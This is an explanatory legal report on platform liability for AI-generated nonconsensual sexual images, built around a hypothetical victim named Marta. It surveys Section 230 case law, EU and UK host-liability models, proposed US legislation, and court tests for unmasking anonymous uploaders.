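# Platform liability for AI-generated sexual images posted by users, and how anonymous creators limit the remedies

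## Who makes, posts and hosts these images, and who can be held liable

A synthetic sexual image, commonly called a deepfake, is a sexual image of a real, identifiable person made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI). When it circulates without that person's consent, it is a form of nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), which also includes genuine private photographs. Sexual images of children fall under separate and far stricter laws on child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

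Platform liability is an online service's legal responsibility for what its users post. It matters especially for AI-generated sexual images because the people who make them often use false names or stay anonymous, so the service may be the only party a victim can find.

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) begins its history of AI-generated sexual images in December 2017, when Reddit users ran a face-swapping model to produce dozens of fake nudes of famous women. The early models took technical skill and gave uneven results. Today a person with no training can upload one photograph to a "nudifier" app and get a fake nude within minutes. Anyone can also download an image model, adapt it and run it at home. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable model variants built to depict particular people,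 which users had downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. The people depicted ranged from world celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Of the 2,000 variants that the researchers examined closely, 96 percent depicted women.

### How many people it affects

A study led by Australia's RMIT University found that 7 percent of more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States had experienced AI-generated image-based abuse since turning 18, according to Xinhua's news report *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026). The study counted making an image, sharing it and threatening to release it as abuse. Almost 87 percent of the victims reported some effect on their health, relationships, work or finances. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) found that 2.2 percent of more than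 16,000 respondents were victims, but that earlier survey covered ten countries, so the difference between the two figures does not measure growth.

Surprisingly, men reported the abuse more often than women in the newer survey (10.2 percent against 3.8 percent). Counts of what is online show the opposite pattern. Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, searched for all 5,872 sitting members of the national parliaments of the European Union (EU) and found 138 women (one in fourteen) and nine men (one in five hundred) in or associated with deepfake pornography. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes the imagery as overwhelmingly targeting women and girls.

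Both results may be right. A survey includes threats and private messages that never reach a public page, but it misses people who do not know that an image of them exists. An audit like Shultz's finds only what a stranger can find. A host's liability usually depends on images that other people can see, so the audit is the better guide to who needs a remedy from hosts, and those people are mostly women.

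### An invented case and its four roles

In a hypothetical case, a woman named Marta posts a photo from a beach holiday online. Someone saves it and uses a web-based AI tool to generate a nude image of her. A pseudonymous account posts the image on a large social network. Within a week, other people have copied it to an image forum that doesn't require names or keep logs, and to a pornography site whose operators live abroad.

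The creator is the person who ran Marta's photo through the tool. The uploader is the person who posted the result, and anyone who copies and reposts it is also an uploader. The social network, the forum and the pornography site are hosts because they store the picture and show it to others. The generator is the AI tool, and its operator is the person or company that runs it.

One party can fill several roles. Marta will probably assume that the same person created the image and first uploaded it, but she may be wrong. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) examines 165 days of posts in communities that trade in these images. Some users requested pictures, others made them to order, and a third group taught newcomers how to make them. So someone with a grudge against Marta may have had a stranger make the image.

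Who runs the image generator also varies. If the creator used a model on a home computer, no company ran the tool or has a record of the request. If a social network builds an image tool into its own service, the same company is both host and generator, as on X in December 2025, when users had the chatbot Grok make thousands of sexualised images of women and girls. Ding and colleagues point out that several US states make it a crime to create such an image but do not clearly or consistently define who, in the chain from model developer to user, counts as the creator.

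Marta may want all three hosts to remove the picture and keep it off. She may also want to find out who did it, recover money for the harm, and see someone punished. The law treats these as separate requests, so she can succeed in some and fail in others.

### Three models of host liability

What Marta can demand from the social network depends on whether she lives in Ohio, Lyon or Leeds.

In Ohio, online services start with immunity under Section 230 of the Communications Act, which the US Congress enacted in 1996. The section generally prevents anyone from holding a service liable for information that another person provided. The service remains responsible for information it developed itself, as Brannon and Holmes (2024) explain in *Section 230*, an overview for Congress. Some courts let a service make some editorial changes to users' material and keep its immunity, but deny immunity to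 a service that materially contributes to the unlawful information, according to the Congressional Research Service's shorter brief, also titled *Section 230*. Courts have read the section broadly, so under Section 230 alone, Marta could not make the social network liable for the picture by writing to it repeatedly.

The second model is the conditional safe harbour, which protects a host only while it meets certain conditions. The United States uses it for copyright because Section 230 does not cover intellectual property claims. Under Section 512 of the copyright statute, a service owes no money for its users' infringements if it cooperates with copyright owners and removes infringing material promptly, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* sets out. The procedure is known as notice and takedown. After the owner sends a complaint, the host must quickly remove the material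 or disable access to it, then take reasonable steps to tell the uploader, who may dispute the complaint in a counter-notification. The Congressional Research Service's *Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) Safe Harbor Provisions for Online Service Providers* describes these steps for the version of the safe harbour that hosts use most.

In Lyon, the hosting exemption in the EU's Digital Services Act sets a similar rule for all kinds of unlawful material. A host is not liable for a user's post if it does not know that the post is unlawful, or if it acts quickly once it does. EU law also forbids member states to impose general monitoring, a duty on hosts to check everything that users post. Much of the work therefore falls to Marta, who has to find each copy and report it. A host that ignores her reports loses the exemption, but to win her case she must still show that the host broke a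 law that gives her a claim.

The third model, direct duties, applies in Leeds. The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires services to assess the risk that their users will encounter illegal content and to run proportionate systems against it, whether or not anyone has complained. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces these duties and can fine a service that neglects them. Marta benefits if these systems stop the picture from spreading, but if they fail, any fine goes to the state rather than to her.

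### Degrees of anonymity

The uploader's pseudonym hides their name from Marta, but the social network typically holds the email address that opened the account and a log of the IP addresses from which it connected. An IP address identifies an internet connection, and the internet provider can often match it, for a given date and time, to a subscriber. With a court order, Marta may be able to make each company disclose its records. Those records may still not identify the uploader, because the email account may be a throwaway, the uploader may have used a service that masks the IP address, or the companies may have deleted the logs. Even complete records identify only the subscriber, who may share the connection with a household.

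The image forum in Marta's case keeps no logs, so a court order against it would yield nothing. Other sites let people post without a name but may still keep logs. On the image board that Medeiros and colleagues studied, posters are anonymous unless they choose otherwise. Only 391 named users appeared, and they wrote 12,069 of the 282,154 comments, so readers could not link the other 96% to any lasting identity. A board like this may still record the IP address behind every post, and whether it does matters far more to Marta than whether posts carry names.

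Even when identifying information exists, Marta may be unable to get it because the pornography site is in another country. Its operators may keep full records but ignore an order from a foreign court. The uploader may also live abroad, in which case Marta might learn their name but still find that no local court will enforce her judgment and no local prosecutor will take the case.

Identifying the uploader does not always identify the creator, since someone who posted an image on a forum may have copied it from a social network. The operator of the AI tool may have better evidence than any host, since it may hold the original photo, the time of the request and, if it charges for images, a payment record.

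Marta may already suspect someone. Hedrih (2026), in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*, reports a survey of 7,231 adults in which 3.2 percent admitted to making, sharing or threatening to share such images, most often of current or former sexual partners. *Traces of Abuse* (2026), a paper on forensic investigation, describes the same pattern for image-based sexual abuse in general, though it notes that friends, relatives, coworkers and strangers also commit it. If Marta does suspect someone, she can use the host's records to confirm her suspicion, which is easier than starting from nothing. The most common reason people gave for sharing the images was fun or a joke, and people who see it that way may not take much trouble to cover their tracks. But 26 percent of sharers said they wanted to destroy the target's reputation, and they have more reason to be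 careful.

### Which aims depend on a name

| What Marta wants | Who can provide it | Does she need the creator's identity? |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Each host | No |
| An end to reposting | Each host, one by one | No |
| The creator's name | A host, the tool's operator or an internet provider, if it kept records | This is the identity itself |
| Damages | The creator or an uploader; a company, if the law makes it liable | Yes against the creator; no against a company |
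| Punishment | Prosecutors; a regulator, for companies | Yes for the creator; no for a company |

Removal is the most attainable aim, because the host controls the copy and can delete it without knowing who made it. But deletion is not always enough. More than a month after the authorities seized the domain of a prolific deepfake site, Shultz found that Google still returned forty-seven records from it. Search engines don't host these images, but they lead people to them. Ding and colleagues count search engines, app stores and payment processors among eleven kinds of technology that keep the trade going.

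Identifying the creator does little to stop reposting. A court can order the creator to delete the file and never post it again, but that order doesn't stop strangers who already have copies from posting them. Marta needs each host to recognise the picture when someone uploads it again, for instance through hash matching, which compares a short fingerprint of every upload with a list of fingerprints of known images. This works equally well whether the creator is a former boyfriend or someone she will never trace.

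The model of host liability matters most for damages. If Marta cannot identify the creator or an uploader, she can only sue a company, and under immunity she cannot hold the hosts liable for what their users posted. She may still have a claim against the tool's operator, because it helped to make the picture. Even if she can identify the creator, she may not recover damages, since many creators will have too little money to pay a judgment.

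Prosecutors can punish a creator only if they can identify someone to charge. Shultz describes Italy's offence of October 2025, which is enforced only if the victim complains and applies to the individual who spread the image, not to the tools or sites involved. Shultz's audit also found that parliamentarians in countries with laws specifically on deepfakes were no less exposed than those elsewhere. Shultz attributes this to weak enforcement, which is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. Some of the laws were less than a year old when the audit was published, and a national offence has little effect on a site or an uploader in another country.

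## Section 230: immunity for hosts from Zeran to X

Whether Marta can sue the social network in Ohio depends on one sentence of Section 230, titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code. Subsection (c)(1) reads, "No provider or user of an interactive computer service shall be treated as the ..." Courts divide this sentence into three elements, and a host is immune only if it satisfies all three.

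The defendant must first provide or use an interactive computer service. The definition covers almost any service that lets many people connect to a server, including the social network, the image forum and the pornography site. Because the immunity covers users as well as providers, a person who copies Marta's picture from one site to another can also try to claim it. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court granted it to a woman who had reposted someone else's defamatory article.

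The claim must also treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of the picture. Most of the hard cases are disputes over this element, because victims' lawyers keep looking for a claim that blames the host for something other than publishing.

Finally, the picture must come from someone other than the host. An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a host that helps to develop a post loses its protection for that post. Courts read "develop" narrowly. In *Jones v. Dirty World* (2014), the federal appeals court that covers Ohio protected a gossip site whose operator chose which submissions to publish and added his own comments. A social network that only stored and displayed Marta's picture has an easier case, since the creator made it with another company's tool. The answer would be less certain if the creator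 had used the network's own AI tool. *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms*, in The Regulatory Review, describes scholars' disagreement on that question.

A separate paragraph, (c)(2), protects a host that removes objectionable material in good faith. It therefore protects the network from a suit by the uploader if it deletes Marta's picture, while (c)(1) protects it from a suit by Marta if it doesn't.

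### Zeran and the unidentified poster

The leading interpretation of Section 230 comes from Zeran v. America Online. On 25 April 1995, six days after the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, someone posted an advertisement on an America Online (AOL) bulletin board for T-shirts with offensive slogans about the attack. Buyers were to call "Ken" at the home number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with the advertisement. Zeran could not change the number because he ran his business from it.

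Zeran called AOL the same day. An employee told him that the company would remove the post but would not publish a retraction. More posts followed over the next four days, and by 30 April he was receiving an abusive call about every two minutes. After a radio announcer in Oklahoma City read out the first post and urged listeners to call the number, he received many death threats and the police watched his house.

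Zeran sued AOL for removing the posts too slowly, refusing to issue a retraction and failing to screen for new ones. In *Zeran v. America Online, Incorporated* (1997), Chief Judge Wilkinson, writing for the Fourth Circuit, held that Section 230 barred the whole suit. The Fourth Circuit is a regional federal appeals court, and its rulings bind only the federal trial courts in its region.

Zeran relied mainly on an old distinction in defamation law. A publisher such as a newspaper can be liable for a libel it unknowingly printed, while a distributor such as a bookshop is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, what it was selling. Section 230 mentions publishers but not distributors, so Zeran argued that AOL was still liable as a distributor once he had told it about the posts. Wilkinson replied that a distributor is one kind of publisher, because a host that receives a complaint has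 to decide whether to keep, edit or withdraw the post, as a publisher does.

He also gave practical reasons. A host that could be liable once notified of a post would have to investigate each complaint, judge whether the post was defamatory and decide whether to risk a lawsuit. Because it could be liable only for posts it kept, it would tend to remove whatever anyone complained about. It would also have a reason to stop screening posts, since finding defamatory ones itself could make it liable too. Congress had in mind *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), in which a New York court held an online service to the strict standard for publishers partly because it moderated its bulletin boards.

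These reasons fit libel better than Marta's picture. To judge a libel, a host has to find out whether a statement is true, which it usually can't do. For the picture, it has to check that Marta is the person shown and that she did not consent. This is a much smaller inquiry, though it still takes work and leaves room for false complaints. The text of Section 230 does not distinguish between the two cases.

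Wilkinson also wrote that the person who had posted the messages would not "escape accountability". He explained that Congress had chosen to spare the intermediaries but still wanted vigorous enforcement of federal criminal law against people who harass others by computer. Yet Zeran never sued the poster. He maintained that AOL's user records were too poor for anyone to identify the person. Wilkinson mentioned this complaint in a footnote but set it aside because the appeal did not raise it.

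Victims can hold an anonymous poster accountable only if someone has kept records that identify the poster, and a host with immunity has little legal reason to do so. Zeran recovered nothing from AOL or the poster, and his separate suit against a radio station also failed.

### Sexual images and impersonation

Cecilia Barnes knew that her former boyfriend was impersonating her online. After she ended their long relationship in late 2004, he posted profiles of her on a Yahoo site with secretly taken nude photographs, an invitation to sex and her work contact details. He also posed as her in Yahoo's chat rooms and directed men to the profiles, and strangers began to phone, email and visit her office.

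Barnes followed Yahoo's procedure and mailed a copy of her photo ID with a signed request for removal. She wrote again a month later, and twice more the month after that, without getting an answer. The day before a local news programme was due to broadcast a report, Yahoo's director of communications phoned her and promised to take her statements in person to the department that handled unauthorised profiles. Barnes relied on this promise and waited. Two months later the profiles were still up, so she sued, and they disappeared shortly afterwards.

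In *Barnes v. Yahoo!, Inc.*, Judge O'Scannlain (2009), writing for the Ninth Circuit, rejected one of Barnes's theories, negligent undertaking, which means that Yahoo had taken on a task and performed it carelessly. He explained that, whatever the claim is called, a court must ask whether the duty comes from the defendant's role as a publisher. Yahoo had taken on the task of removing profiles, and removing material is something publishers do.

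O'Scannlain treated Yahoo's promise to remove the profiles differently. Under the contract doctrine of promissory estoppel, a court can enforce a clear promise if the person who received it foreseeably changed her position in reliance on it. He reasoned that Yahoo's duty would then come from its intention to bind itself, and that Section 230 does not protect a company from its own promises. A person can promise to remove a page without removing it, so making the promise is not an act of publishing. The distinction is fine, since both claims concern the same profiles staying online for the same two months. But it allowed the case to continue, and in December 2009 the trial judge refused to dismiss the promise claim, according to the Digital Media Law Project.

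Marta could use this theory without knowing who made or posted the picture, but only if an employee had made her a definite promise. A general policy against sexual images or an attempt to help is not enough. A host can avoid the risk altogether by telling complainants that it does not intend to be bound. Damages may also be small, because some courts award only what the person lost by relying on the promise.

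Matthew Herrick's lawyers tried to avoid Section 230 immunity by arguing that the dating app Grindr was a defective product. Herrick's former boyfriend had created Grindr profiles impersonating him and sent other users to his home and workplace. In January 2017, on the day Herrick sued, a New York state court ordered Grindr to disable the accounts. Grindr moved the case to federal court, where the judge declined to extend the order and later dismissed the claims.

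In *Herrick v. Grindr LLC* (2019), a Second Circuit panel upheld the dismissal of a suit by a man whose former boyfriend had impersonated him on the app. Herrick argued that Grindr lacked safety features against impersonation. The panel found that he was still suing over publishing, because such features would have helped him only by making the profiles harder to post or easier to remove. Herrick also blamed the function that showed users' locations. The panel treated the location as information from the former boyfriend, because Herrick had left the app before the harassment began. It considered Grindr's tools neutral because they worked the same way for honest and malicious users.

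Herrick also sued over Grindr's own statements, alleging fraud, false advertising and a broken promise. The judges rejected these claims without relying on Section 230. The fraud and promise claims failed on causation because Herrick had closed his account in 2015 and would have suffered the same harassment if he had never read the company's terms. Barnes was better placed because Yahoo had made her a personal promise after the harm began, and she had stopped pressing the company because of it. Marta's position is closer to Herrick's, since the uploader could have posted her picture whether or not she had an account on the network.

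The Herrick ruling has no precedential effect, and the Supreme Court declined to review it in a one-line order (*Herrick v. Grindr LLC*, 2019). Carrie Goldberg, one of Herrick's lawyers, had presented the case as a test of whether the immunity has any real limits (Goldberg, *Herrick v. Grindr*, 2019).

Barnes and Herrick sued under state law. In February 2026 a federal claim also failed. It relied on a statute that lets people sue anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses an intimate image of them without consent, with damages of $150,000. The plaintiff, whom the court called John Doe, sells sexual content on the subscription site OnlyFans and has appeared in studio pornography. Someone copied his work to X without permission. Doe told X that he did not consent, then filed a suit that Varona (2026) described in *X Corp. Beats OnlyFans Creator's Revenge Porn Suit* as a proposed class action.

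Chief Judge Reed O'Connor, of the federal trial court for northern Texas, dismissed the case. One main reason, according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *X and XXX (but No XX)*, was that the statute excludes commercial pornography unless someone produced it by force, fraud, misrepresentation or coercion. Doe argued that the copier had committed fraud by breaking the sites' terms of use. O'Connor rejected this argument because it would bring any unlicensed copy of commercial pornography within the statute and make the exclusion meaningless.

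That reason would not affect Marta, who never sold sexual pictures of herself, but O'Connor's other reason would. He held that Section 230 barred the claim in any case, because a user had supplied the images. Doe's images were genuine, so the case did not raise the question of whether the statute Doe sued under covers AI-generated images. A trial judge's ruling binds no other court, but this one applies the broad reading of Section 230 that most appeals courts have adopted. Under that reading, Marta's claim against X would fail even if the statute does cover AI-generated images.

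### The exceptions

Section 230 does not affect several bodies of law, including federal criminal law, so federal prosecutors can charge a host like anyone else. Since May 2025, they have also been able to charge the new offence of knowingly publishing intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without consent (Deseret News, 2025). But a victim can't use a criminal statute to sue for damages. When two boys sued Twitter for possessing and distributing child abuse images of them, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred the claim.

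The exception does not extend to state crimes. State prosecutors can charge Marta's uploader if they can find the person, but Section 230 overrides state offences that would punish the host as the publisher of the uploader's picture. Another exception covers laws on the privacy of electronic communications, but these chiefly concern interception and access to private messages and have little to do with a picture posted openly.

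Victims have had more to argue about under Section 230's exception for intellectual property. Courts agree that copyright claims fall outside the immunity, but they disagree about the right of publicity, a state-law right to control the commercial use of one's name or face. In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), the Ninth Circuit limited the exception to federal intellectual property. The court reasoned that state intellectual property laws differ widely and people in every state can see the same website, so one state's definition should not decide how far a federal immunity reaches.

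The Third Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021). Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia newscaster, learned in 2018 that a photograph of her in a convenience store, taken without her knowledge, was circulating online. She did not know how it got there. One copy appeared in a Facebook advertisement for a dating app. Another, on the image site Imgur, drew indecent comments from Reddit users. Hepp sued the companies under Pennsylvania's right of publicity.

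Judge Hardiman, writing for a two-judge majority, noted that the exception covers "any law pertaining to intellectual property". He reasoned that Congress could have specified federal or state law here, as it had elsewhere in the same subsection. He also found that legal dictionaries generally treat the right of publicity as intellectual property, either by name or by analogy with trademarks. Judge Cowen, dissenting, would have limited the exception to federal law and, at most, state laws that match it. He accused the majority of creating a split between the appeals courts.

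Hepp's claim against Facebook went ahead although she could not identify who had put her picture online. This makes the ruling attractive to victims of anonymous creators, but Hardiman stressed that it was narrow. Pennsylvania's statute protects only people whose likeness has gained commercial value through their own time, effort or money. The claim against Facebook also concerned an advertisement that seemed to show Hepp endorsing a product. The Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Third Circuit Holds that Newscaster's Right of Publicity Claim can Proceed* notes that Hepp had also complained that the uses were sexually degrading. But the right of publicity compensates people for lost commercial value and does little to protect their feelings. Reddit and Imgur left the case because their business in Pennsylvania had too little connection with the photograph for a court there to hear the claim.

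Marta's claim would fail even in Pennsylvania because she has no public reputation to sell. An Instagram influencer with a commercial following might succeed there if an advertisement for a nudifier app used a fake nude of her. Hepp's reasoning would be much harder to apply to an ordinary pornographic post. Neither appeals court's ruling binds judges in Ohio. In Texas, O'Connor took the narrower view and confined the exception to established rights under federal law.

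Congress added an exception for sex trafficking in 2018. It allows a victim to sue a company that knowingly benefited from taking part in trafficking, but the Ninth Circuit requires proof that the company's own conduct was criminal. The suit against Twitter shows how demanding this requirement is. A trafficker posing as a classmate obtained nude images from two boys, one of them 13, and blackmailed them into making more. A video of the images later appeared on Twitter. One boy and his mother both reported it, and he sent his ID, but Twitter replied that it had found no violation of its policies. The company removed the posts nine days after the first report, and only after the Department of Homeland Security intervened. By then they had drawn more than 150,000 views.

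In *Doe 1 v. Twitter, Inc.*, Judge Forrest (2025) accepted that Twitter knew what the posts contained because it had reviewed them, but held that failing to remove them was not the active participation in trafficking that the exception requires. If the exception does not help those boys, it will not help Marta, who was not trafficked.

Two of the boys' claims survived. One relied on the federal duty to report child abuse images to a national clearinghouse. No such duty covers images of adults. The other concerned the design of Twitter's reporting system, which made users search for a separate form instead of using the ordinary report function. Forrest found that this claim did not depend on Twitter's role as a publisher.

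Eric Goldman, a law professor, objects in *The Ninth Circuit Finds Two New Ways to Undermine Section 230* that every plaintiff will now allege a deficient reporting system. He is probably right, but alleging a defect is easier than proving that it caused the harm. If the network read Marta's report and decided to do nothing, a better reporting form would not have changed the outcome. The Supreme Court declined to review the case on 18 May 2026 (*Doe v. X Corp* docket, 2026), although Senator Hawley (2026) had urged the justices to clarify the scope of Section 230.

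When a claim survives in the Ninth Circuit, the host may now have to defend it for longer. In August 2026, *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Nguyen, 2026) dismissed Meta's immediate appeal of rulings that had denied it immunity. Unless the trial judge permits an early appeal, the plaintiff can demand documents and testimony from the company, which may matter as much as the claim itself to someone who does not know who posted an image.

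### Proposals to amend or repeal the section

States have little power to change these results. Texas required online services to monitor and filter certain material, but the Fifth Circuit held that Section 230 overrode the requirement. The serious proposals are therefore addressed to Congress.

In 2017 the law professor Danielle Citron and the legal writer Benjamin Wittes suggested that a host should keep its immunity only if it takes reasonable steps to prevent or address unlawful uses of its service. Under that rule, a court hearing Marta's case would ask whether the network had a working complaints system, whether anyone read the complaints and whether the network tried to stop copies. She would not need the creator's name to prove any of that.

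Critics reply that reasonableness is a question of fact, so a host could no longer count on getting a suit dismissed early. A small forum without lawyers might remove every post that drew a complaint, or close. Techdirt's *Section 230 Holds On As Grindr Gets To Use It* (2019) made a similar objection to Herrick's suit, predicting fewer online services and more censorship if Grindr lost. The danger is real for small hosts, but a court could consider a host's size when deciding which steps were reasonable.

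The Deepfake Liability Act, or H.R. 6334, would write a duty of care into Section 230. Representatives Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, introduced it on 1 December 2025. Under the bill's text, in U.S. Congress' *Deepfake Liability Act* (2025), a host would keep its immunity only while it operated a reasonable process against cyberstalking and "intimate privacy violations", a term that includes realistic synthetic sexual images. The process would have to include:

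- measures to prevent such abuse as far as practicable;
- a clear way for victims to request removal;
- logs of the data needed for legal proceedings about the abuse;
- a way to remove or block material that a court has found unlawful; and
- anything further that the Federal Communications Commission finds necessary.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 already requires platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours, and H.R. 6334 would add the threat of losing immunity. In KSL's *Maloy's bipartisan bill aims to curb nonconsensual deepfake pornography*, Maloy said platforms "don't have any reason to do enough". Rep. Auchincloss's office (2025) likewise argued that immunity removes platforms' incentive to deal with harmful content.

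Of the bill's provisions, the logging requirement bears most directly on anonymous creators. Marta's image forum keeps no logs and faces no penalty for that now, but under the bill it would lose its immunity. A complaint like Zeran's about AOL's records would then have legal consequences. The bill does not say which data a host must keep or for how long, so much would depend on the rules the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) writes to implement it. Hosts would also log the data of people with good reasons for anonymity, although the bill would let hosts use it only for these legal proceedings.

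The bill removes a defence without creating a new right to damages, so Marta would still have to show, for example, that the network was negligent or had broken some other law. Read literally, the text also withdraws the whole immunity from any host that lacks the required process, even in suits that have nothing to do with sexual images.

The objection about over-removal has some force, because the bill protects a host that removes material in good faith, even if the material turns out to be lawful, while a host that keeps it up risks losing its immunity. A complainant must swear to being the person depicted, but need only state a good-faith belief that there was no consent. Wilkinson's other worry, that hosts would stop moderating, is weaker, since a host that did so would not meet the bill's conditions.

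Congress has not acted on the bill. The official record, GovInfo's *Deepfake Liability Act* (2025), lists the last action as the bill's referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on the day it was introduced. LegisLetter's bill tracker page, *H.R. 6334*, showed no later action as of April 2026.

Sunset bills would go further and end Section 230 altogether, usually after a delay that gives Congress time to write a replacement. A draft AI bill from Sen. Blackburn's office includes one, the "Sunset Section 230 Act." If Congress wrote no replacement, Marta could argue, as Zeran unsuccessfully did, that the network became liable as a distributor when she reported the picture.

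Wilkinson's two objections apply most strongly to repeal. A host that receives a complaint would have a strong incentive to remove the post, and a host that screens uploads would acquire knowledge that could make it liable, which a careless competitor would lack. If courts followed Stratton Oakmont, moderating would again increase a service's exposure to liability. They might not, since that was one trial court's decision and another court had treated an online service as a distributor in 1991, so it is unclear which rule would return after thirty years.

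Opponents of all these changes would rather target the people who make the images. *Paris Hilton Is the Legal Voice We Need for Deepfake Concerns*, a Bloomberg Government commentary, supports a bill that would give victims a civil claim with damages starting at $150,000. It welcomes the bill partly because it would leave Section 230 intact and spare platforms the cost of detection. Such a law would help a victim like Barnes, who knew who had posted her photographs. Marta would first have to find out whom to sue, and Section 230 does not require hosts to keep the records that could identify that person.

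## Identifying an anonymous uploader

Marta can't collect money from someone she knows only by a pseudonym, but American courts will let her start a lawsuit against that person as "John Doe." The immediate purpose is unmasking, which means getting a court to make a service reveal who is behind an account.

### From the complaint to the first subpoena

The complaint identifies the account, describes the picture and states a legal claim against whoever posted it. Ohio has no law specifically on deepfakes, according to Cole's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (2026), so Marta would have to rely on general claims such as libel, intentional infliction of emotional distress, or false light, which means publicly portraying someone in a false and highly offensive way. Ohio allows only one year to sue for libel. She would probably file in a state court, because a federal court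 can usually hear state-law claims only when the two sides are citizens of different states, and nobody yet knows where Doe lives.

Marta then needs permission to demand evidence early. Parties normally can't demand documents and testimony from each other until they have met to plan this stage, called discovery, but Marta can't meet someone she can't identify. *Strike 3 Holdings, LLC v. John Doe* explains that federal courts therefore allow limited discovery right after the complaint is filed, so the plaintiff can learn whom to serve with the papers. The judge will usually ask whether Doe is a real person within the court's reach, what the plaintiff has already done to find them, and whether the claim could survive a motion to dismiss. State courts have similar procedures.

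A single request for early discovery can involve many companies. *Tentative Ruling* (Hammock, 2025) describes a Los Angeles suit by a woman who said that people she had sent nude images to used the images to impersonate her and shared them without her consent. She sought early discovery from Instagram, Telegram, X, Google and the company behind the messaging app Tellonym.

Marta's lawyer next serves the social network with a subpoena, a binding demand for records. It can cover the account's name, email address, phone number and IP log. Federal privacy law generally stops the network from giving a private litigant the contents of users' messages. If the network is in California, an Ohio subpoena must go through California's procedure, and the company can contest it there. In 2025 Meta and Pinterest objected to naming the people behind allegedly defamatory accounts, arguing that disclosure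 would violate the First Amendment, according to Midpage's *Jones v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025).

The network usually emails the account holder before it hands anything over. Doe then has a few weeks to ask the court to quash (cancel) the subpoena, and can do so anonymously through a lawyer. This notice is fair to Doe, but it also gives a guilty uploader time to delete other accounts.

### The right to speak anonymously

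Courts protect Doe at this point because the First Amendment covers anonymous speech. The leading case is *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax, some signed only "concerned parents and tax payers", and Ohio's elections commission fined her $100 for leaving off her name. The Supreme Court struck down the law behind the fine, reasoning that honest authors may hide their names because they fear retaliation or ostracism, or simply want privacy.

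A subpoena is backed by a court's power, so the First Amendment limits it. *Identifying Unnamed Online Speakers* (Bick, 2013) reports that before 2001, plaintiffs filed thousands of suits a year to identify people online, and courts enforced the subpoenas almost automatically. Some plaintiffs sued only to get the name. A company could find out which employee had criticised it, fire that person and drop the suit.

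In *Dendrite International v. Doe No. 3* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court put conditions on disclosure. The law firm Skadden summarises them in *Trends In Protection Of Anonymous Online* (2018). The plaintiff must:

1. notify the anonymous poster of the request;
2. identify the statements that are the basis of the claim; and
3. produce evidence that establishes a prima facie case, meaning some proof of every element of the claim.

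If the plaintiff does all this, the court balances the poster's right to speak anonymously against the plaintiff's right to a remedy. Dendrite, a software company, did not get the poster's name because it could not show that the messages had harmed it.

The Delaware Supreme Court simplified the test in *Doe v. Cahill* (2005). Patrick Cahill, a town councillor, had sued over blog posts that referred to his "character flaws" and "mental deterioration", as the *Doe v. Cahill amicus* brief recounts. The court kept the notice and evidence requirements and dropped the other two as unnecessary. It required enough evidence to survive a motion for summary judgment, meaning enough for a reasonable jury to find for the plaintiff. Plaintiffs did not have to prove things that only the anonymous defendant could know, such as the defendant's state of mind. Cahill lost because no reasonable reader would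 have taken the posts for statements of fact.

Arizona's appeals court followed Cahill in *Mobilisa v. Doe* but restored the balancing step. Skadden's *The 21st Century Federalist Papers* (2015) lists eleven states and the District of Columbia as having some version of these tests. The list was not meant to be complete, but Ohio isn't on it, so Marta's judge might have to choose among other states' rulings. The Ninth Circuit relied on Cahill in 2010, but Allen (2011) argues in *Ninth Circuit Unmasks Anonymous Internet Users and Lowers the Bar* that the court applied it in a way that made disclosure easier. The judges thought the kind of speech should matter, with a political critic getting more protection than a business rival.

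### How a fake nude fares under the tests

Marta should do well because she can identify the post exactly and has most of the evidence herself. She can swear that she is the person shown, that she never posed for such a picture and that she consented to nothing. She can also put the beach photo next to the fake.

Fabrication helps the victim in a libel claim, because libel requires a false statement and a genuine photograph may be hard to call false. In *A.Z. v. Doe* (2010), a New Jersey student wanted to identify whoever had emailed her school a photo linking her to a game of beer pong. The sender stayed unknown, as internetcases reports in *Anonymous sender of beer pong email gets to remain unknown*. The student had no good evidence that the accusation was untrue. Marta does not have that problem if people believe her picture is real.

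Her case gets weaker if the uploader labelled the picture as AI-made or posted it on a forum only for fakes. Doe can then argue, as in Cahill, that nobody would take it as a statement of fact, which undermines her libel and false light claims. She can still sue for emotional distress, but she must prove extreme conduct and serious harm. A politician would face a further obstacle, because the Supreme Court has protected crude parody of public figures. A law written for these images would remove most of these obstacles by making it unlawful to publish them without consent, however they are labelled.

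The balancing step should also favour Marta. Judges mostly use it to protect people whose speech the public may need to hear. In late 2025 Judge William Alsup refused to make Reddit identify users who had accused a guitarist of sexual misconduct, and called the request "overreaching" (Curcio, 2026, *Judge Rejects Royel Otis Guitarist's Bid to Unmask Reddit Users*). A fake nude of a private person has a weaker claim to that protection because, unlike an accusation that may be true and may warn others, it is false and warns no one.

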